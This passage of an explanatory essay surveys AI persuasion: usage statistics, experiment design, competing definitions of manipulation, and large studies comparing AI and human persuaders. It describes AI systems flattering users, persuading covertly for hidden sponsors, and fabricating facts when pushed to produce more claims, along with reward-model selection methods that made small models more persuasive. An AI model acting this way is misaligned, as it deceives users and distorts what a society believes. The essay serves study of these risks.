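# AI persuasion at scale and its effect on what a society believes

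## Beliefs, persuasion and how their change is measured

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or attitude through communication. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a vaccine is safe. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as making that vaccine compulsory. Newspapers, preachers, advertisers and friends all persuade people. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now do so too, in conversation, on almost any subject and with millions of people at once. Researchers want to know how much these conversations change individuals' beliefs and attitudes, and whether those changes add up to a change in what a whole society believes. They also ask how the conversations affect collective sense-making, which is how a society gathers evidence, argues and forms beliefs through media, science, conversation and politics.

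In one week, a user might ask an AI assistant whether rent caps work, whether she can stop taking a blood-pressure tablet that makes her dizzy, and who was right in a quarrel with her sister. She did not ask to be persuaded, but any of the answers may leave her with a new belief. Many millions of people ask similar questions of much the same software every week, so a slight slant in its answer about rent caps reaches a very large number of people.

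### Three routes of influence

A party, a government, an advertiser or the company that runs the assistant can instruct or train the AI to persuade users, for example to support the rent cap. The AI may argue openly (overt persuasion) or work the argument into ordinary answers without telling the user (stealth persuasion). Either way, whoever directs the AI chooses the position, and the AI pushes everyone who talks to it in that direction.

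Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts warrant, can change beliefs without anyone planning it. If two sisters quarrel and each tells the same assistant her side, it may well tell both that they were right. Each then becomes more confident in her own view, so the gap between their opinions grows while the average hardly moves.

Reliance on the same few AI systems can spread errors through a society even when the systems are honest and do not flatter their users. People who consult different friends, doctors and newspapers pick up different mistakes, and some of those mistakes cancel out when people argue or vote. If most people consult the same two or three systems, a single error or omission reaches them all, and fewer people hold the view that would correct it.

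The routes can combine, since a campaign that controls one widely used assistant already has an audience. Any of them can also become manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning.

### How many people ask, and about what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users as of late September. That figure probably counts some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 usage study, which says this may happen when a person has several accounts or visits from two devices without logging in. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of the overlap. Use also varies widely between countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimated that more than half the population used AI in some countries, and probably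 under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The fullest breakdown for the United States is Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults. About half (49%) used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 24% used them daily. Among all adults, 42% used them to search for information, 20% to seek medical advice, 13% to get news and 10% for emotional support or advice. ChatGPT alone reached 44% of adults, or roughly nine in ten chatbot users, and Gemini came second at 24%. The survey also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. That figure may matter more for the route through shared systems. It is larger than the share who use chatbots, so many people read AI answers without seeking out an AI.

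Figures on political use depend heavily on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September in which 21% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Three weeks later, 8% told Pew they were using chatbots for election information, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Unlike Pew's question, AP-NORC's included planned use and covered AI in general, not just chatbots. A local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), adds that 71% of these users checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, sought suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

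Both polls probably understate political exposure. The user who asked about rent caps was not, in her own mind, looking for election information.

Far more people ask AI about health and personal matters. Gallup found in the last months of 2025 that 25% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice, mostly to supplement their care. SSRS (2026) reports 32% from a poll for the health-policy organisation KFF a few months later. In Britain, a poll of 2,000 adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that 21% use chatbots for personal guidance, including 42% of Generation Z adults. *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (Christian Daily International, 2026) reports that 54% of those users found the AI more helpful than family and friends. The poll does not show whether they got better advice or more agreeable advice. The habit is even more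 common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

News is a smaller but growing use of chatbots. Weekly use for news was 10% across 48 markets, up from 7%, according to the University of Oxford's summary of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2026. In the same survey, trust in news was 37%, its lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015.

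### How companies train assistants on human ratings

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, often relying heavily on human ratings. In the standard method, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out in 2022, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The score measures approval, which is an imperfect guide to truth. If raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100, the reward model learns to score flattery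 about 0.2 points higher, and training then pushes the assistant towards flattery in every kind of conversation. If developers instead reward answers by how far they change readers' minds, the same method trains the assistant to persuade. Companies now supplement human raters with AI raters and automatic checks, which changes whose approval counts, but approval is still not the same as accuracy.

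### How a persuasion experiment works

Usage figures measure people's exposure to chatbots, not how much the chatbots influence their beliefs. People who ask a chatbot about rent caps may be younger or more undecided than people who do not, or may have been about to change their minds anyway. Experimenters address this problem by randomly assigning participants to different conversations, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance.

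Each participant first rates a statement, such as "The city should cap rents", from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One group then talks with an AI that argues for the cap, while an active control group talks with the same AI about something neutral, such as cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Sitting at a screen, chatting with a machine and answering the same question twice can all shift a rating slightly, and the control group lets researchers subtract those shifts.

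Here is an invented experiment with five people in each group.

| Conversation | Ratings before | Ratings after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent cap | 20, 35, 50, 60, 85 | 30, 40, 65, 60, 90 | 50 | 57 |
| Cooking | 15, 40, 50, 65, 80 | 15, 45, 45, 70, 85 | 50 | 52 |

The rent-cap group rose by 7 points and the cooking group by 2. The effect is the difference, 5 points on the 0–100 scale. (In real studies researchers usually compare the later ratings while adjusting statistically for the earlier ones, which answers the same question more precisely.)

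Counting supporters, meaning people who gave a rating above 50, produces a quite different number from the same ten people. Before the conversations, each group of five had two supporters. Afterwards, the rent-cap group had three and the cooking group had two, so the share in favour differed by 20 percentage points. That whole difference came from one person who moved from 50 to 65. Researchers report both kinds of result as percentage-point effects, and a reader who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of four.

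To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. The ten ratings taken beforehand have an SD of about 23 points, so the 5-point effect is 5/23, or roughly 0.2 SD. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle of the group past about 8% of the others.

Ten people are far too few for a reliable estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Here the interval runs from about −2.5 to 12.5 points, which includes no effect. With 1,000 people in each group and the same spread in the results, it would narrow to between 4.6 and 5.4. Real participants' ratings vary more. If the changes in their ratings had an SD of 20 points, the interval would run from about 3.2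 to 6.8. Studies in this field are so big for this reason. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* describes research on nearly 77,000 participants in Britain.

A change in opinion measured a minute after the conversation may fade within days, so the better studies add a follow-up survey. Suppose that a month later the rent-cap group averages 54 and the cooking group 51. The effect is then 3 points, and persistence, the share of the initial effect that remains, is 60%. Some people do not answer the follow-up, which can bias the result. If the people the AI annoyed are the most likely to drop out, the remaining group will look more persuaded than the original group was.

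This design suits directed persuasion best, because the experimenter knows the direction of the push. It can miss the effects of sycophancy. If an assistant moves supporters of the cap up by 5 points and an equal number of opponents down by 5, the average effect is near zero, so researchers have to measure movement relative to each person's starting point, or how certain people become. The effects of shared reliance are even harder to measure, because the relevant outcome is how alike people's errors become across a population, and researchers can learn little about that by randomly assigning individuals to one conversation each.

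### What political scientists expected before chatbots

Long before anyone tested AI persuasion, researchers had tested leaflets, phone calls, doorstep visits and television advertisements, and most had come to expect small effects. Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign and found that it mostly strengthened leanings people already had. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested political advertisements in 59 experiments and reported in 2020 that the average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale.

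The usual explanation for the small effects of campaigning in general elections is that voters know the parties well, pay little attention to campaigns, and hear from both sides. Effects can be larger when these conditions don't hold. Kalla and Broockman found some persuasion in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters can rely less on party labels. This evidence is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot will swing many votes for president. It is a weaker guide to how a chatbot might affect someone with no settled view on rent caps who spends ten minutes asking it questions and getting replies to her own objections, which a leaflet can't provide.

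Researchers and commentators have reached five main views about where this leads:

- Persuasive AI gives the people who operate it power over public opinion.
- Agreeable assistants weaken their users' judgement, even though nobody intends it.
- A society that leans on AI for its information and arguments could become worse at working out together what is true.
- AI moves people towards evidence and expert opinion, and so tends to leave them better informed.
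- The persuasion that researchers measure in experiments will mostly fail to carry over to daily life, where people can ignore the machine and hear from many other sources.

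## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

These views disagree partly about what counts as harm. Suppose a campaign's chatbot uses accurate figures to persuade a thousand people to support rent caps. One observer may call that democratic argument and another an abuse of power, and no experiment will settle the matter if they are applying different standards. Researchers usually consider influence harmful when it becomes manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the usual distinction: persuasion offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them.

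The contrast is harder to apply when the deception is partial or when nobody planned it. Four invented chatbots show where the definitions disagree:

- The honest partisan announces that it works for a tenants' campaign and argues for a rent cap. Every fact it cites is true.
- The fabricator is the same chatbot, except that it adds invented facts, such as the results of a study that nobody carried out.
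- The flatterer is an ordinary assistant with no position on rent caps. It tells a user that her half-formed opinion is unusually perceptive, and would have told her so whichever opinion she held.
- The hidden advocate helps a user with her household budget. The campaign has paid for it to favour the cap, so it works true arguments for the cap into its advice without telling her.

### Hidden influence

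Concealment is central to the most influential definition. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A weakness might be a low mood, a bias such as clinging to the first number one hears, or ignorance of a fact.

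Concealment matters because people who know that someone wants to sway them can allow for it. A user talking to the honest partisan can discount its claims, look up the landlords' case or leave. The user with the budget doesn't know that there is anything to discount. The fabricator also manipulates, because it hides the fact that its evidence is false, even though it is open about its aim.

Recent work on chatbots still mostly emphasizes concealment when defining manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) defines it as covertly pursuing an undisclosed objective to which the user has not consented. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar definition and cites evidence that chatbots with hidden incentives can shift people's beliefs during everyday requests for advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation more broadly, as influencing people without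 their full awareness or understanding.

If manipulation requires hiding something, it matters what has to be hidden, because almost nobody fully understands how an assistant arrives at its answers. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the fact that a machine wrote the text. If it is the last, every unlabelled AI-written leaflet is manipulative, even if it is accurate. Klenk also describes manipulation that people can see. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers may feel the pull even though they know the trick. A company makes a subscription exhausting to cancel, and its customers see what it is doing.

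Defenders of the hidden-influence definition reply that people who recognise the pressure and give in have acted for a bad reason or under coercion, but have still made their own decision. Klenk's practical objection is harder to answer. If influence stops counting as manipulation once the target notices it, the obvious remedy is to tell people to be more alert, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the target. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, arguing that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but that using it as a test can backfire.

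### The means of persuasion

Another approach is to look at the methods a persuader uses. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. An AI persuades rationally when it offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It manipulates when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. This definition of manipulation requires neither concealment nor intention.

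They group the mechanisms by how likely each is to do that damage:

| Risk | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception; manipulative strategies | Fake expertise, fearmongering, gaslighting |
| Intermediate | Human-like traits; trust and rapport; changing how choices appear | Simulated emotion, flattery, sycophancy, cherry-picking |
| Lower | Personalisation | Fitting an argument to a person's interests |

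On this account, the flatterer can manipulate without meaning to, and so can the honest partisan if it leaves out the facts that matter most. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations often mix good and bad methods. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session.

Researchers can count how often an AI uses manipulative tactics. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy experiments, a control group read one-sided statements on cards, while other participants talked to an AI that covertly tried to move them for or against a policy. The researchers told one version of the AI to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people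 or invent facts. A second AI then checked the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how often they changed beliefs.

Such tactics may still work in other settings. In the health experiments, the version told to use them reversed more people's preferences than the other did. But the policy result suggests that the number of manipulative tactics an AI uses doesn't reliably predict how many minds it will change. Whether an AI counts as manipulative also depends on the definition. Both versions had covert goals, so by the hidden-influence standard even the one told not to deceive was probably manipulating people. Akbulut and colleagues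 say that rational persuasion needs transparent goals, which the hidden advocate lacks even though its facts are true.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional. That would clear the flatterer, and perhaps all software. Carroll and colleagues break the problem into four questions:

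- Incentive: would influencing the person improve the score that the system receives in training?
- Intent: does the system behave as though it were reasoning or planning about how its influence serves some objective?
- Covertness: how far is the person unaware of the way the system is trying to change her?
- Harm: is she worse off than she would have been without the influence?

An assistant trained on human ratings has an incentive to flatter, because raters tend to like praise. This incentive doesn't establish intent, since training may never lead the system to act on it. Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. It distinguishes a systematic pattern from a fluke, and one possible test is to change the circumstances. If praise stopped working on a user, switching to another way of winning her approval would look like planning, while continuing to praise her would look more like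 a habit.

*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark covering 15 manipulation strategies, uses a cruder but more practical test. It compares a model's written reasoning with what the model then tells the user. For example, a reply counts as fabrication if it gives specific figures without solid evidence for them in the reasoning. The test's weakness is that the written reasoning may leave out what actually produced the answer.

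Klenk would not require intention. On this view, influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and its method was not chosen in order to show people good reasons. Klenk's example is software that tests several versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells most. If the winning page tricks visitors, it manipulates them even though the site's owner never intended the trick, because the software chose the page purely for its effect. Training on human ratings can work similarly, so the flatterer manipulates if training favoured praise because praise won approval. The honest partisan might be manipulative too, if the campaign picked its true facts only because they had moved voters in tests.

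This standard may count too much as manipulation. Klenk accepts that dressing up for a job interview is not manipulation, yet candidates choose the suit for its effect. One could answer that the suit gives the employer a reason to hire the candidate, because it shows that the candidate takes the job seriously. But an equally generous reading would excuse much advertising.

People remain responsible for the software they build and, as Carroll and colleagues stress, talking about a system's intent does not absolve its designers. A company that knows its ratings reward flattery and keeps training on them unchanged is at least reckless.

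*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the broadest definition. It considers "directed social influence and manipulation", which means changing people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what you want. This includes lying, building relationships and reshaping common knowledge (what everyone knows that everyone else knows). The definition excludes the flatterer, unless someone uses the flattery to get something, such as a renewed subscription. It covers the other three chatbots, so it is useful for estimating how much power an AI gives its operator but does not separate fair argument from fraud.

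### Judging by the result

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what has happened to the user rather than on the manipulator. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions are out of line with her values. A conversation with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions.

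Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. After talking to an AI, she might believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. Or she might know what the forest is worth but be pressured, without noticing, into judging that economic needs should override protecting it, against her own values. Or she might see the facts clearly and want to protect the forest, but ask the AI to write her public comment to save time, and submit a text that misstates her position. The AI could just as easily mislead her in the opposite direction.

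The framework concerns outcomes, not abilities. The woman in the last version could still have written her own comment. Losing a skill is not disempowering in itself, and people who navigate by GPS are no worse off for never having learned to use the stars. Deferring to someone else is not necessarily a problem either. A doctor has great influence over a patient, but this disempowers the patient only if the doctor fails to act in what the patient considers her own best interest.

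Transcripts seldom show what people truly value, so when Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million real conversations, they mostly rated disempowerment potential, meaning how far a conversation could disempower the user. On their scale for distorted beliefs, simple sycophancy is mild, biased information is moderate and fabricated information is severe. An AI that presents only one side could score worse than one that flatters the user, even if its facts are true and it is open about its aim.

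One objection is that the framework treats a lie and an honest mistake alike. Under the framework, an assistant that passes on an outdated figure in good faith has still disempowered the user a little. Ignoring intent is a problem when assigning blame, but it helps when studying what a society believes, because the false belief is the same in both cases.

A more serious objection is that somebody has to decide which beliefs are accurate and which values are authentic. Doctors can say whether it is safe to stop taking a blood-pressure tablet, and economists can check what happened to rents in a city. But nobody can check in the same way whether a voter's new enthusiasm for rent caps is really her own. If she later regrets it, that is some evidence that it wasn't, but she won't regret an influence she never notices.

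### The four cases compared

The table gives the likely verdict on each chatbot. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition, so their row is based on the assumption that manipulation must be both covert and intentional.

| What is decisive | Honest partisan | Fabricator | Flatterer | Hidden advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes | No, if nobody intends it | Yes |
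| Incentive, intent, covertness, harm (Carroll and colleagues) | No, because it is open | Yes | Unclear, because intent is uncertain | Yes, though the harm is debatable |
| Means of persuasion (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No, unless it cherry-picks | Yes | Yes, if the praise impairs judgement | Probably, because it passes off advocacy as neutral help |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Only if it picks facts purely for effect | Yes | Yes, if training favoured praise for the approval it won | Yes |
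| Directed influence (Linch) | Included | Included | Not included | Included |
| Disempowerment (Sharma and colleagues) | Only if its selection misleads | Yes, if the user believes it | Yes, if the user believes it | Only if her beliefs, values or actions go astray |

Only the fabricator gets much the same verdict under every definition. Definitions based on intention count the hidden advocate's conduct as manipulation but not the flatterer's. A definition based on results can do the reverse. If the advocate's true arguments leave the user better informed, and supporting the cap fits her values, then by that definition she is not disempowered, even though the campaign used her without her knowledge.

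### True claims in overwhelming numbers

A persuader who argues honestly for one side may be the most important case, though it looks like the easy one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that AI persuaders had an advantage because they produced more information quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

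An AI can make claims faster than a listener can check them. If it makes 25 claims in ten minutes and each takes three minutes to verify, she needs an hour and a quarter. El-Sayed and colleagues say that an argument in technical language the listener can't follow is manipulation masked as rational persuasion. An argument too long for her to check seems similar, although one can argue that a flood of true claims respects her reason better than anything else could, since each claim gives her something to check.

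Klenk points out that we often take a credible person's word at face value, and that this is hardly manipulation. Similarly, nobody verifies a whole encyclopedia before trusting an entry. But an encyclopedia's editors don't choose entries to win an argument, and someone who selects facts for that purpose can mislead without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes.

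How much facts should change a listener's mind depends on how they were selected. Suppose a listener thinks a rent cap is equally likely to help or harm tenants. If it would help, 60% of the relevant facts favour it; if it would harm them, 40% do. A favourable fact drawn at random then multiplies the odds that the cap helps by 60/40, or 1.5. Ten such facts, drawn independently, multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the listener's confidence that the cap helps from 50% to 98%. But a partisan with a large stock of facts could find ten favourable ones whether the cap helps or harms tenants. A listener who knows that the partisan chose the facts, and finds them no stronger than she expected, should stay at about 50%.

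That is why the honest partisan's openness is useful. The hidden advocate's user mistakes the same ten facts for a fair sample and may become almost certain, when they should barely have changed her mind. Concealment can therefore make people's beliefs less accurate even when every sentence is true. Researchers who tested only whether she had her facts right would miss her overconfidence.

Listeners may not discount an open partisan's claims as much as they should. More information may give people more good reasons, or it may give them too much to check for what is missing. The result that Hackenburg and colleagues report fits both explanations. An experiment that gave participants time and independent sources before their final rating would help tell them apart. Until then, it seems fair to say that supplying a lot of information is not manipulation in itself, but becomes so when the persuader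 relies on the listener being unable to keep up.

### How the definition changes the risk

Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, which light up some things and leave others in the dark. If concealment defines manipulation, the danger is the undisclosed sponsor, so labels look like a remedy and an openly partisan chatbot is no concern however many people it convinces. If manipulation depends on the means of persuasion, developers can look for bad tactics and train them away, but a system that persuades millions with sound arguments doesn't count as manipulative.

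Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI could search for actions that benefit both the listener and its operator, then present true evidence for them. Binder expects that sufficiently intelligent systems could become far more persuasive than people by this method alone. If so, operators would still have a great deal of influence without any manipulative tactics, and Forethought's broad definition would be the better guide to the risk. Judging persuasion by its results instead makes flattery and ordinary error the leading concerns, and makes it less important whether anyone meant harm.

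Most of these definitions were written for one person in one conversation. They apply poorly when many people rely on the same honest assistant and its errors spread, because the assistant has not deliberately hidden anything or exploited anyone, and each user may know more than before.

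## The view that persuasive AI gives its operators power over public opinion

By most of these definitions, an operator can gain power over what a public believes without manipulating anyone. It may be enough to hold more conversations than rivals and change minds in a larger share of them. Campaigns have always been short of people who can persuade well. A good canvasser talks to one voter at a time, has to learn the issues, and may refuse to argue for a cause she dislikes. An AI can talk to a million voters in one evening and argue whichever side its operator chooses.

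Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that elections, legislation and fundraising often go to the side that persuades more people, which has so far depended partly on the talent and motivation of each side's advocates. If AI argues better than any human advocate, the outcome could depend on who has the best system, and a campaign with a weak case could beat one with a strong case. Scammers and covert propagandists would also gain, because a shortage of skilled workers has held them back.

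Persuasive AI could concentrate power in the governments, large companies and rich campaigns that can buy better systems than everyone else, or in the companies that build those systems. Even if every campaign can use the same AI, the company that builds it decides which positions it will argue for. If the best model writes strong arguments against rent caps but refuses to write any for them, the tenants' campaign loses ground to the landlords, even though both pay for the same subscription.

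This argument could fail if AI is no more persuasive than skilled people, if it is so widely available that rival campaigns cancel each other out, or if it can't get voters to listen. Researchers have tested the first possibility most thoroughly.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

The largest experiments are reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). They involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political positions. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but their conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with a control group.

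The researchers varied one feature at a time to see what each contributed:

| Change | Comparison | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer | GPT-4o from March 2025 against August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | Reward model picks each reply | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | Reward model picks each reply | 0.6 |
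| Prompt | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | AI has information about the user | 0.4 |
| Conversation | Against a 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |

Size only partly explains how persuasive a model is. The researchers took open models of different sizes, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them the same post-training. The larger ones were reliably more persuasive. But size predicted little among commercial models, which companies train in their own undisclosed ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o persuaded people more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 did, although outsiders believe those two are much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was presumably the same size, by more than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in training compute.

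The researchers first post-trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which made no reliable difference. Then they built a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made the open models a good deal more persuasive. The preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that it raised the persuasive effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

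In a statement published by the University of Oxford, Kobi Hackenburg concluded that very small, widely available models can be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. If so, power might spread to anyone with a laptop, including propagandists, and a large company's safeguards would do little to stop them.

In the experiments, however, the reward model used to select Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with measured results. Someone copying the method would need a similar reward model and similar data, both harder to get than the small model. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, withholds most transcripts from their later experiments, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

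Personalisation did surprisingly little to make the AI more persuasive. Fears about it go back to Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy accused of using Facebook data to target voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI each participant's starting opinion and reasons, trained models on details such as age and party, and built a reward model that used the same information. None of these methods added more than a point to the persuasive effect. People may differ less in what persuades them than campaigns assume. A conversation may also make a profile redundant, since a user who objects that rent caps reduce building has already told the AI which argument to answer.

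The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The source of these gains matters as much to the argument about power as their size. Prompts are free to anyone, which helps small campaigns. But only GPT-4o's developer controls the post-training that made it more persuasive, and that improvement may have been a side effect of work on something else.

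### More facts, and more false ones

The "facts and evidence" prompt made the AI more persuasive than seven other prompts did, including some that psychologists might have favored. Moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, which encourages people to talk about their experiences.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the prompt's success to information density, the number of checkable factual claims the AI makes in a conversation. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all versions of the AI, and 75% among commercial models.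 This evidence is strong but partly correlational, because the researchers randomized the prompts rather than the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make the AI sound more confident or choose better arguments.

The extra claims were less reliable. An AI with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer, more persuasive GPT-4o was also about 12 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports an explanation from David Rand, one of the senior researchers: an AI pushed to produce more facts eventually runs out of true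 ones and starts making some up.

On this account, falsehood is a by-product of the method and does not itself persuade. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence either way. Stronger evidence is that, among versions making the same number of claims, those making more false ones were not more persuasive.

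The most persuasive combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one, and about sixteen true ones instead of five. A listener who could tell them apart would end up better informed. But in the contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Listeners therefore put little pressure on an operator to be accurate.

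### When a single message does as well

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find that conversation made AI more persuasive. It reports two experiments run in May 2024 with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion, or picked a side if they had none. Some people read one general message, and others read a message tailored to their background. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued with them directly. With a fourth group, the AI used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

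Nearly all of these changed attitudes, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the plain message. Motivational interviewing was often the least persuasive, and it had no reliable effect on attitudes toward immigration.

The two sets of results on personalisation don't really conflict. The British experiments, which had twenty times as many participants, put its benefit at 0.4 points, while Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more.

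The British and American results on conversation are harder to reconcile, but they may differ less than they appear to. In Britain, a conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a message. For a message with a 3-point effect, that would add 1.5 points, which is about the smallest difference the American experiments could detect. The American conversations also lasted a few minutes at most and used an older model.

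Information density is another possible explanation. Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept the substance constant, and summaries of the AI's core arguments were similar in every condition. If people respond to the amount of new information, repeating the same case over six turns should add little. Motivational interviewing, which offered no new information, should do worst, and it usually did. In Britain, the message was only 200 words long, while a nine-minute conversation had room for many more facts, so the conversation's apparent advantage may have come partly from its length. An experiment that put the same claims into a long message and a conversation could separate the effect of length from that of conversation. Even if the long message did equally well, conversation might still matter to a campaign, since few voters will read a five-page leaflet on rent caps but some will answer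 a text message.

### Against the best human persuaders

Because outperforming a short message is an easy test, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who had proven skill at persuasion and good reason to try. Nearly 7,000 people took part as listeners, in 18,978 conversations. In the opinion experiments, they discussed ten British policy questions by text, without knowing whether their partner was human. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

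The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to people who argue professionally or in competitions. The tournament winners were the top 87 of 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for bonuses and a top prize of £1,000.

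| Persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group the human came from. In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, no individual had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

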